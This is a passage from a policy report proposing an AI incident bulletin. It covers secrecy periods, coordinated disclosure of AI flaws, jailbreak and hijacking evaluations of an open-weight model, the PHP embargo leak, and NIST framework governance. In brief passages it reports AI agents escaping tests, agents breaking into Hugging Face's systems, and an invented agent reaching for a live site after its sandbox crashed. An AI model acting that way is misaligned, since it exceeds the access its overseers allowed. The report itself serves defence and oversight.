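| The developer's name, if not already public | Public after two years | An independent panel, for one year at a time, with a published reason |
| Trade secrets | Confidential for three years | The same panel, if the company shows that release would still cause harm |
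| An individual reporter's identity | Deleted when follow-up questions end, and never published | The reporter, who may agree to stay in contact |
| Victims' personal data | Deleted when the analyst has confirmed the event | Nobody, unless a law requires the operator to keep it |

With a default like this, someone has to make a case for keeping a file secret. Otherwise, a busy operator will leave old files closed because opening them takes work. An editor should still check each file before release, in case it contains hazardous details that have a different release schedule.

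The two-year wait is a compromise without much evidence behind it. Many states give injured people two or three years to sue, so a company's name might come out while a lawsuit is still possible, and some companies will report less as a result. Waiting five years would worry them less, but by then the public would be reading about models that hardly anyone uses. The operator should review the waiting period after the first two years, when it can compare the number of reports it receives with the number of incidents that come to light in other ways.

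Companies have to accept the expiry dates before they report, because an operator can't cancel a legal promise of secrecy by changing its policy. TLP has no built-in expiry, but a caveat can add one, for example "TLP:AMBER until 1 March 2027, then TLP:CLEAR".

An outside auditor should also read a random sample of the withheld entries. Suppose the operator is withholding 300 entries and 10% of them should be public. An auditor who reads 30 at random has at least a 96% chance of finding one or more of the mistakes (1 − 0.9³⁰). The Government Accountability Office would suit this job because the 2002 infrastructure law lets it see protected submissions. The auditor should publish the number of entries withheld, the number it disagreed with, and how often the panel granted each company an extension. Readers could then check whether the bulletin's funders get more extensions than other companies.

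### If someone steals the reports

The operator's files would be an excellent target for spies and criminals, because they would describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. In 2015, for example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an attacker had got into its bug tracker with a password that a privileged user had reused on another site. The attacker read about 185 private entries, 53 of them on severe vulnerabilities, and Mozilla believed that the attacker had used one of these vulnerabilities against people browsing the web. Mozilla had fixed 43 of the 53 before the attacker saw them, which greatly limited the damage.

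Government hosts are vulnerable too. In January 2024, attackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence of data theft, but it had to warn the plants that data might have been stolen.

The operator can reduce the damage from a theft by deleting sensitive details sooner. Suppose it receives 772 reports a year, as in the earlier staffing estimate, and 10% of them contain details that an attacker could use. A thief would find about 232 sets of these details if the operator keeps them for three years, but only about 19 if it deletes them after 90 days. Investigators might later need something that the operator deleted, so the developer should keep the full technical record, and the bulletin's entry should note where it is.

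Reporters' names should be in a separate system with different passwords and staff, so that one stolen login isn't enough to link an engineer to a report. The most dangerous material, such as a working jailbreak for biological weapons advice, could stay on a machine with no network connection, or never leave the developer. These precautions slow analysts down, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to copy a restricted file into an email.

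A theft may still happen, and the operator should plan for it before the bulletin opens. The operator should tell everyone who submitted reports within a day, even if it doesn't yet know what the thief took. It should also send developers a list of every unfixed weakness described in the stolen files, because they have to assume that an attacker now has the same list.

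## When to release vulnerabilities and evaluation findings

Restrictions on who may read an entry are usually temporary. The operator eventually has to publish some of what it knows, and a public notice reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. Publishing too early tells attackers about a weakness that nobody can fix yet, but if the operator waits too long, they may find it themselves while forty pharmacies carry on as normal. People in software security have dealt with this problem for about thirty years.

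### How coordinated disclosure works in software

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the supplier privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. Suppose a researcher finds that she can get into other people's accounts through the login page on the pharmacy chain's website. This is an ordinary software bug that doesn't involve AI.

1. *Private report.* She sends the supplier a description and the smallest demonstration that proves her point. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests replying within two or three business days. It also recommends a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident.
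2. *Embargo.* She and the supplier agree on a date for publication. Until then, only people who can fix or contain the problem get the details.
3. *Fix.* The supplier writes a fix and she checks that it works. Engineers also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
4. *Publication.* The supplier releases the fix, with a CVE number and an advisory that anyone can read.

A deadline stops the supplier from keeping a researcher waiting indefinitely. Many researchers allow 90 days. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers AI as well as other software. If a supplier doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if no fix exists.

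Flaws that reach CISA this way are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use, such as spying. An AI bulletin would need the same exemption in writing, because few developers would report a weakness in their own model if an intelligence agency might keep it secret and use it.

### Where AI breaks the sequence

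An engineer can often correct a login page with a few lines of code, but *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that to correct a model, the developer may have to retrain it, change its design or redefine what it is for. The developer can block the phrase that makes the pharmacies' assistant leak prescriptions, but a slightly different phrase may work the next day, so an embargo that lasts "until the fix" might never end. The operator should instead set an end date and use the time before it to prepare a measure that pharmacies can take without a fix, such as cutting the assistant's access to customer accounts.

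A developer can also change a model it hosts overnight without users noticing, and then nobody can reproduce the flaw. CISA discourages silent fixes in ordinary software because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it repairs. A silent fix to a hosted model protects every customer at once, but it leaves other developers unaware that their models may have the same weakness.

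Developers train similar models in similar ways, so their models often share weaknesses. An embargo may therefore have to include several developers and the companies that build on their models. CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, and that long ones don't necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. As a made-up example, suppose that each week attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw and each organisation in the embargo has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that the flaw is found or leaked within four weeks is then 25% with two organisations and 64% with twenty (1 − (0.95 × 0.99²⁰)⁴).

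It can also be hard to tell whether a model has a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, and Cattell and colleagues think even thousands of missed emails might change little. A reliable way to get past the filter would matter more. A report therefore usually needs to include how often the failure occurs, although some failures are unacceptable even once.

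Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have, so holding back a finding until the developer responds is mostly pointless. The people who have to defend against the model or stop using it are the ones who need time.

### Who decides that something is a flaw

Cattell and colleagues would replace the universal definition of a vulnerability with each company's own description of its model. Under their proposal, called coordinated flaw disclosure, a company publishes a *model card* that states the model's purpose (its intent) and its limits and known problems (its scope). Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The company checks that the samples support the report, and can reject it if they are too few or unrepresentative.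 It then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent.

A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask the company for evidence, including confidential data that the reporter may not see, and settle the dispute privately. If it upholds the report, the company has to start dealing with the flaw. The system would keep the samples and retest later versions, since a flaw can disappear in one version and return in the next.

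A panel would help the pharmacy technician whose report the assistant's developer dismisses as a normal error, because the technician could otherwise only go public. There are several objections, though.

- *A company can write a vague card.* The less a company promises, the fewer flaws anyone can report. Cattell and colleagues found the card for one Mistral model too sparse for their process. Their remedy is to bring widespread uses into scope even if the company never planned for them, but somebody has to decide how many pharmacies make a use "common".
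- *Some disputes are about values.* A panel might have to rule on whether a model is politically biased, and whichever way it ruled, some people would stop trusting it.
- *The panel may be slow.* Cattell and colleagues expect companies and reporters to settle most cases directly. If only a tenth of 772 reports a year went to appeal, the panel would still have about three new cases every two weeks.

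The proposal was tried at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. McGregor and others later reported that 495 hackers tested an open model called OLMo. Representatives of the developer's own safety programme judged the submissions, so the event was a poor test of how an independent panel would handle an uncooperative company.

The 2025 proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center, summarised by Longpre and Appel, focuses more on getting reports to the right people. It also calls for company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and for legal protection for good-faith testers. It would do little to settle disputes over whether a report is valid, so the two proposals fit together fairly well.

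A warning bulletin should adopt the panel but not let it delay urgent alerts. The operator can tell pharmacies to switch the assistant off without first deciding whether leaking prescriptions violates a model card. The panel would be more useful in disputes that are less urgent, such as whether a developer has fixed a flaw or whether to extend an embargo by a month.

### What evaluators and developers publish

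An evaluation finding has no victim, and there may be nothing to repair. For example, a model's ability to break into computers may come from the same skills that make it a good programmer. The timing of a notice therefore depends mostly on whether people can already use the model. Before release, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release, but once the model is out, defenders need to know soon, particularly if the weights are public.

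CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the centre now called CAISSI, shows how much an official evaluator can publish without giving attackers much help. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that its hacking abilities were similar to those of a leading American model released in February.

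GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests from CAISI, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

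| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Z.ai on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Scores and comparisons with other models | Scores on coding and other benchmarks |
| Hacking ability | Scores and comparisons | No results |
| Resistance to hijacking by attackers | Success rates for 31 public attacks and for new ones | No results |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Refusal rates and level of detail | No results |
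| Kept private | The biology questions, the malicious requests and the hijacking test | Unknown |

Keeping a test private also stops developers from training a model on its questions, but outsiders can't check it. The biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a reader can't tell how much the model would help someone. The assessment also has no section advising defenders. A bulletin could add one, for example advising hospitals to assume that attackers now have a free tool about as good as the best available in February.

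Developers that publish results on dangerous capabilities often give too little detail for anyone to check their conclusions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Disclosing this was responsible, but "couldn't rule out" could mean anything from a faint possibility to a near certainty. The bulletin's operator could ask the company for a probability range and have a second team confirm it privately.

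### Early warning of dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed an early warning system for such capabilities. Developers, testers and others would report evidence of a worrying capability to a coordinator, voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders in government and industry, who would analyse them and prepare.

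Suppose that in March a developer discovers that its next model, due in June, finds flaws in old hospital software far faster than any existing model. Telling hospitals in March instead of on launch day would give them three months to replace their oldest systems or disconnect them from the internet before the model is released.

Parts of this system already exist. NIST assigns CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group that tests models for national security risks and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Officials can learn about a new capability through these arrangements, but neither CAISI nor TRAINS is responsible for warning hospitals about it.

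A warning system also needs a trigger for reporting. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as models improve. A developer could promise to report whenever a test result crosses a threshold in its own framework. Companies would set different thresholds, and one that wanted to avoid reporting could change its threshold. But developers could start doing this immediately, whereas agreeing on a common threshold might take years.

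One stronger objection is that an agency might want to use a new hacking capability before helping anyone defend against it. The exemption from the equities process should therefore cover capabilities as well as flaws. The other is that false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings, as a hospital might after spending a million dollars preparing for a model that turns out to be harmless. To limit this, the operator should state how confident the testers are and recommend cheap precautions first.

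### Which facts should go public

For most findings, the operator can publish that a capability or weakness exists, how severe it is and what defenders should do, but withhold how to obtain or exploit it.

| Fact | Public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What defenders should do | Yes, at the top | It is the purpose of the notice |
| That the problem exists | Yes, once defenders can act on it | People can't prepare for something they haven't heard of |
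| How severe it is, compared with other models | Yes | Readers need to know how much effort it deserves |
| How often it succeeded in tests | Usually, as a rounded figure | A reader needs to distinguish a fluke from a habit |
| The test questions and the model's answers | No, if they are hazardous | The answers may be the dangerous part |
| How testers got the result | No | It would save an attacker the work |

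For example, if testers find that a model can help someone get past the checks on buying a controlled drug, the public notice could say that the model's safeguard fails in about a third of tests and tell pharmacies to confirm unusual orders by phone. It wouldn't include any prompts or explain which check failed.

Attackers can learn from even a careful notice that a weakness exists and is worth searching for. Withholding the method also makes it easier for a company to claim that the finding was wrong, so an independent team should reproduce the result under the operator's supervision. The notice should name that team.

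### Weighing early release against delay

The choice between publishing now and waiting depends on three estimates:

- *p* is the chance that attackers will get the information anyway during the wait, through their own discovery or a leak.
- *A* is the harm that would follow if attackers learned it from the notice.
- *D* is the harm that the notice would prevent if attackers already had the information.

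Publishing now does extra harm, *A*, only if attackers would not otherwise have found out. Waiting does harm, *D*, only if they find out anyway. If the probability that they find out anyway is *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from publishing and *p* × *D* from waiting. The operator should publish when *p* × *D* is larger, which happens when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

The table applies this rule to a four-week wait. All the numbers are invented except *p*, which comes from the leak calculation above. The patchable flaw is in the software around the pharmacies' assistant, and its developer expects a fix in four weeks. The unpatchable flaw is in an open-weight model that many hospitals have downloaded.

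| Case | *p* | *A* | *D* | Cost of publishing now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable, no fix yet, two organisations know | 25% | $10m | $5m | $7.5m | $1.25m | Wait |
| The same flaw, twenty organisations know | 64% | $10m | $5m | $3.6m | $3.2m | Nearly even |
| Patchable, fix ready | 25% | $1m | $9m | $0.75m | $2.25m | Publish |
| Unpatchable, general warning | 25% | $2m | $12m | $1.5m | $3m | Publish |
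| Unpatchable, method of attack | 25% | $40m | $1m | $30m | $0.25m | Withhold |

A fix strengthens the case for publishing the patchable flaw because it reduces what attackers can do and gives defenders something useful to install. The unpatchable flaw will never have a fix, so waiting gains little. But the operator can publish a general warning and withhold the method of attack. The warning lets hospitals limit what the model can access, while the method would help attackers much more than it would help hospitals.

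Nobody will know these figures precisely, but the operator only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold. The threshold is 14% for the general warning and 98% for the method. The operator should therefore keep the method secret unless attackers almost certainly have it.

Older evidence suggests that independent discovery is fairly uncommon. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders found about 6% of the flaws in one private collection each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, who studied flaws in browsers and other widely used software that year, estimated the rate at 15–20%. At those rates, and with no leaks, even the general warning in the table could wait four weeks. But the estimates predate AI tools that search for flaws, and two teams that give the same code to the same model may well find the same bug. An operator that relies on the old estimates will probably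 wait too long.

The rule also treats all harm as interchangeable. The operator shouldn't weigh a weakness that could help someone cause mass deaths in the same way as one that could leak prescriptions. Before considering the release of a weakness that could help cause mass deaths, the operator should be nearly certain that attackers already know how to exploit it.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

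In October 2026, an embargo broke on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The maintainers planned to publish fixes on 22 October.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how several people broke the embargo on 20 October. An anonymous post about the PHP flaws soon came down, but screenshots had already spread. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws, remarking that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". PHP released the fixes on Wednesday.

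The leaked information was accurate about the severity but wrong about most of the details defenders needed. People kept sharing one setting as a fix, and nobody mentioned the stopgap that worked. The leak therefore gave attackers a day's warning and many defenders bad advice. A prepared notice would have helped, so on the first day of any embargo, the operator should write a short alert containing the best available stopgap and decide who may release it if the information leaks.

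The embargo may have failed earlier than anyone realised. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, three days before the public leak, so somebody had either found the flaws independently or heard about them privately. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the flaws long before the public did. Once attackers are using a flaw, *p* is effectively 100% and there is little reason to withhold a stopgap. But security firms may have recognised the October attempts only later, when searching their records, so the maintainers might not have known that attacks had begun.

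The fixes didn't end the danger either. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after their release, and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was and use that against anyone who hasn't installed it. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. A month later, a related flaw reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

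The PHP case supports keeping embargoes short and assuming that they will leak, but it doesn't show that embargoes don't work. PHP could release its fixes a day early because they were almost ready. Without an embargo, defenders might have learned of the vulnerability before they had a fix to install.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The federal government's second test is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order called for and the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is meant to collect the many flaws that AI tools discover, remove duplicates, check which are real, and help get the most dangerous ones fixed. It can't order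 a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose coordination centre has handled disclosure for decades. A month after the launch, most of the experts Cybersecurity Dive asked doubted it would work.

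- *Capacity.* Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, thinks the coordination centre lacks the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months.
- *Coverage.* Most researchers will still go to the software's maker first. Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard expects people to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination.
- *Security.* A central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target, as the bulletin's own files would be.
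- *Leadership.* Moussouris argues that researchers trust the coordination centre and CISA, while the Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission.
- *Duplication.* Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor sees no need for the government to step in, because private groups already do this well. He would rather rebuild CISA.

Some of these experts have a stake in the answer, because Chainguard runs its own coordination project and Corridor sells AI coding security. But Lorenc supports part of the plan, saying that government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could be valuable if it checks reports before they reach maintainers, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected.

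Dealing with vulnerabilities after Gold Eagle has done its job may be the hardest part. Luta Security argues that the bottleneck is the process of dealing with bugs, and was never finding them. The security firm Mandiant found that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If attackers already have a week's lead, a clearinghouse that takes another week to sort reports will mostly send outdated information. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

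Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, while the bulletin would mostly handle flaws in AI itself. The operator should therefore send a report of an ordinary bug in a pharmacy's website to VINCE, but keep the report about the leaking assistant. Some cases will belong to both, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test through an unknown flaw in a software tool. The tool's maker needs a private report and time to write a fix. But other laboratories can check for escaped agents the same day, and the operator can ask them to do so without revealing how the agent got out.

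## Governing the bulletin through the national risk management framework

The operator needs rules on which reports to accept, who may read them and when to publish a dangerous detail. Someone has to write those rules, settle disputes about them and change the ones that turn out to be wrong. If NIST sets the rules and a separate body runs the bulletin, the natural place to put them is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), because many organisations that build or use AI already structure their risk work around it.

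### The framework in December 2026

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST calls the first version, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a "living document" that it will review regularly. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, named the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 in line with the White House's preferred term for AI. The announcement's diagram still shows the four functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

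The provision numbers below come from version 1.0, which is still the only finished text, and they may change. Its third Govern category is about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes that category and renumbers the rest, the provision on sharing information will change from Govern 4.3 to Govern 3.3. The bulletin's charter should therefore give both the number and the text of each provision it relies on.

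The revision also shows the risk of putting the bulletin's categories in the framework. The White House decided what the framework should stop mentioning, without a vote in Congress. A later administration could remove a type of harm from the bulletin in the same way.

### The provisions on sharing

Several parts of version 1.0 of the framework already deal with incidents, including Govern 4.3, Map 5.1 and Govern 6.2 (NIST, *AI RMF Core*, 2023).

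| Provision | What an organisation should do | What this means for the pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.3 | Have practices for "AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing" | Somebody's job includes spotting a leak and telling others |
| Measure 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and use this feedback in evaluating the system | A customer can report bad dosing advice, and the next test covers it |
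| Manage 4.3 | Communicate incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and document the response | Patients learn that the assistant revealed their prescriptions |
| Map 5.1 | Estimate likely harms using sources that include "public incident reports" | The chain checks what went wrong elsewhere before it buys an assistant |
| Govern 6.2 | Plan for failures in high-risk AI systems from other companies | Staff can answer questions if the assistant goes offline |

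Map 5.1 gets less attention than the others, but it may be the best reason to connect the framework to a bulletin. It calls for organisations to draw on public incident reports, which they can do only if someone publishes them.

NIST's *Playbook*, a more detailed companion to the framework, says organisations "may consider" sharing incident information with users, affected communities, the AI Incident Database, a similar collection called AIAAIC, or the CVE list. It also suggests protecting insiders who report serious problems and having a policy on public disclosure.

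The generative AI profile of July 2024 goes further, with incident disclosure as one of its four main topics. A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology, industry or use. In this one, NIST observed that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents. It suggested that organisations track errors and near misses, review their response after an incident, and settle on a minimum set of facts for each report, such as the system, the date, a description and who was affected.

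All this leaves three questions open.

- *To whom?* "Relevant" people could mean the developer, the patients, a database or all of them.
- *When?* There is no deadline, so a report six months later is as good as one the same day.
- *In what form?* The list of minimum facts is a start, but each organisation chooses its own.

If the pharmacy chain waited until spring to report an autumn leak, then emailed only two lines to a database, nobody could show that it had departed from the framework. NIST wrote that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", which is reasonable for a document that has to suit both a bank and a toy company. A profile for the bulletin could be more specific: "Send a first report to the national bulletin within 72 hours of discovering an incident or near miss that could recur elsewhere. Say what you don't know yet." The 72-hour deadline matches the coming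 rules in New York and Illinois.

### NIST's workshop report and the question of who reports

IR 8621, NIST's report on the May 2026 workshop, covers participants' views and the main findings but does not set out new guidance. NIST's notice lists future work on information sharing, resources to help model developers prepare, and an update of SP 800-61, its guide to handling cyber incidents. NIST has not yet settled who should tell whom, since the list also includes "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users".

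NIST's published agenda for the workshop included an hour-long panel on responsibilities when AI agents are involved. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face was one of the panellists. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Until NIST divides up the responsibilities, a profile for the bulletin could assign them according to what each party can see.

| Party | What it can see | What the profile should ask of it |
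|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, model versions, the same failure at other customers | Report to the bulletin, warn customers, keep the evidence |
| Deployer, such as the pharmacy chain | The permissions it gave the assistant, and who came to harm | Report to the bulletin and the developer, tell the patients |
| User | The answer on the screen | Nothing compulsory, but an easy way to report |

If the developer and the deployer both know about a problem, both should report it. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has reported it. The operator can merge two reports in minutes.

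The bulletin shouldn't simply copy its scope from NIST's planned guidance. NIST's workshop slides limit the guidance's strand on misuse and malfunction to harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". A pharmacy AI assistant's advice to take a double dose of painkillers is probably a public safety matter. Wrongly telling older customers that their insurance won't cover a medicine might not be, but other pharmacies would want to know about it.

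### Three documents, two of them binding

A framework that nobody has to follow can still govern a good deal if other documents refer to it. The bulletin would need three.

1. *A profile*, written by NIST, would contain the definitions, the actions that participants should take and the date of the next review. Anyone could ignore it.
2. *A participation agreement* would bind organisations that want the detailed notices for defenders. They would promise to respect access limits, use the information only for safety, and report what the profile describes.
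3. *The operator's contract* with the agencies that pay for the bulletin would make the operator follow the profile. An operator that sat on reports or skipped its annual report would be in breach.

So the word "voluntary" applies to a laboratory deciding whether to take part, but not to the operator.

This arrangement can't compel a company to report if it hasn't signed an agreement. It also can't give reporters legal protection. Even if NIST wrote in a profile that regulators would not use the reports, the Federal Trade Commission or a state court could disregard it. Protection would still depend on the statutes discussed earlier.

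A bulletin profile might increase a company's legal risk. NIST is drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile is voluntary, but the consultancy KPMG thinks regulators and others may use it as a benchmark for diligence. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a bulletin profile the same way, by asking why the company skipped a suggested action. This gives companies a reason to follow the profile, but also a reason to keep it vague. When NIST (2026) revised its cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturers after public feedback, it clarified that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory.

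### Levers that could give the framework force

| Lever | How it works | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | Agencies buy only from suppliers that follow a NIST document | Yes for cybersecurity, only partly for AI |
| Other contracts | A hospital or city requires the same of its suppliers | Possible now, but scattered |
| State law | Following the framework gives a company a legal defence | Yes, in Texas |
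| Sector supervision | Examiners ask how a regulated firm manages AI | Yes, for banks, though not specifically for this framework |
| Insurance | Insurers charge less or offer cover | Barely |
| Federal statute | Congress requires someone to follow the framework | No |

Purchasing has the best record of making voluntary guidance binding. NIST's SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, is guidance, but a standard clause in defence contracts obliges contractors to follow it and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. White House memoranda of April 2025 require agencies to test and monitor AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but they don't oblige every supplier to follow the AI RMF. An agency buying an AI assistant could add a contract clause requiring the supplier to report incidents and near misses to the bulletin.

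A purchasing clause would reach every company that sells AI to the government, including most of the large developers. But a supplier that fears losing a contract will write a guarded report, so the clause should require only the basic facts.

Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has given companies a defence if they find a violation through internal review and "substantially" comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. If NIST added "report near misses to the national bulletin" to that profile, companies that rely on the defence would have a reason to report them, and the Texas legislature wouldn't need to vote again. The incentive would be weak, because a company can substantially comply with a long document while skipping one line.

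The change from "AI" to "SI" could make the Texas law's reference to the NIST profile unclear. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the White House order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, but the Texas law names the profile by its title, which includes "artificial intelligence". If NIST reissues the profile under a new title, a company and the state's attorney general could argue about whether it is still the same document. NIST could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the new profile replaces the old one.

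Other states have tried the same approach. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a defence against data-breach lawsuits to companies that follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a similar one. Colorado wrote a defence based on the AI RMF into its 2024 AI law but postponed the law before it took effect, so companies can't plan around that defence.

A framework from the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Its sixteen components include supplier risk, cybersecurity, and reporting. An examiner could ask whether the bank receives the bulletin's notices and who reads them, but should not ask the bulletin's operators what the bank has reported.

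Insurers would need loss data before they could reward companies that report, and the bulletin might eventually supply it. At least one start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already links insurance to a standard that draws on the AI RMF. But many insurers have been looking for ways to exclude AI risks from their policies, and the bulletin should not depend on insurance incentives in its first few years.

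The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025, would have required federal agencies to use the framework. The president could do much the same by order, as in 2017, when agencies were required to adopt the previously voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. Such an order would be a quick way to begin, since it would bring in reports about the government's own AI systems.

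Some organisations need no requirement or incentive to report to the bulletin. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template for public agencies, based on the AI RMF and SP 800-61, that covers five phases from preparation to what happens after the incident. Adding a step for reporting to the bulletin to templates like this would take almost no effort, and a small town's only IT manager is more likely to read a template than a NIST framework.

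### The governing rules

These rules could go into the profile and the operator's contract. The numbers are suggestions.

| Rule | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The bulletin warns people who can act and learns from patterns. It does not assign blame or pass reporters' identities to enforcers. |
| Membership | Anyone may report, free of charge. Organisations that want notices for defenders sign the participation agreement. No group holds more than a third of the seats on the advisory board. |
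| Conflicts of interest | Staff and board members publish their financial interests and past employers each year. Nobody works on a report about a company that employed them in the past two years or in which they own shares. |
| Appeals | A developer named in a notice may appeal within 30 days. Three people from outside the operator decide within ten working days. The notice stays in force meanwhile, with a line saying that the developer disputes it. |
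| Budget | Two agencies pay under a five-year contract. The operator publishes what it spends and takes no money from companies that it may have to write about. |
| Annual report | By 31 March the operator publishes the number of reports and notices, its delays, its corrections, the appeals and the entries it is withholding. |
| Change procedure | NIST proposes a change, takes comments for 30 days and explains its decision. An urgent change takes effect at once but lapses after 90 days unless NIST confirms it. |
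| Sunset review | In the fourth year the auditor recommends keeping, changing or closing the bulletin. If nobody acts on the recommendation, the bulletin continues for a year on the same terms. |

The last rule is softer than a normal sunset clause, which closes a programme unless someone renews it, because the 2015 information-sharing Act has shown how much uncertainty such a clause can cause. But a bulletin that continues by default may outlive its usefulness, so the one-year limit is meant to make someone decide whether to keep it.

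Developers will care most about appeals. If a notice names the wrong version of a pharmacy assistant and three hospital chains cancel their contracts with its developer, the panel should be able to order a correction as prominent as the original notice. But it shouldn't withdraw an accurate notice because it cost someone money. A fair appeals process also protects the operator. People generally can't sue the federal government for libel, but that immunity doesn't automatically extend to a nonprofit contractor, so a nonprofit should have defamation insurance before it names anyone.

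Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, so strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink an already small pool of staff. The draft rule therefore bars people from particular reports rather than from the job. But if two analysts in a team of four came from the same laboratory, only two could handle that laboratory's reports. The operator should avoid hiring that way, even if the candidates are excellent.

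The Paperwork Reduction Act could slow the bulletin down. It applies when a federal agency sponsors a form that asks ten or more people the same questions, even if answering is voluntary. The White House budget office must approve the form, usually after public comment periods of 60 and 30 days, so adding one question about an AI agent's permissions could take more than three months. The operator should get approval for a short form with a large free-text box, and ask any new questions by phone while waiting for approval to add them.

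The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a board that advises a federal agency to meet in public, and the board's charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it. The Act usually doesn't apply to a board that advises a nonprofit operator. Open meetings would suit a board that discusses only policy, and they would make it harder for a developer to lobby quietly for a weaker definition of "near miss".

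### From five near misses to a suggested action

An invented case shows how the bulletin and the framework could work together. In January 2027, a hospital software company is testing an AI agent on a practice copy of a website for ordering medicines. The copy crashes, the agent tries to use the real site, and a firewall blocks it. The company reports a near miss, and the bulletin's operator mentions it in the monthly digest. By April, four other organisations have reported similar near misses. In all five cases, the agent found the real site's address in the practice copy because nobody had removed it.

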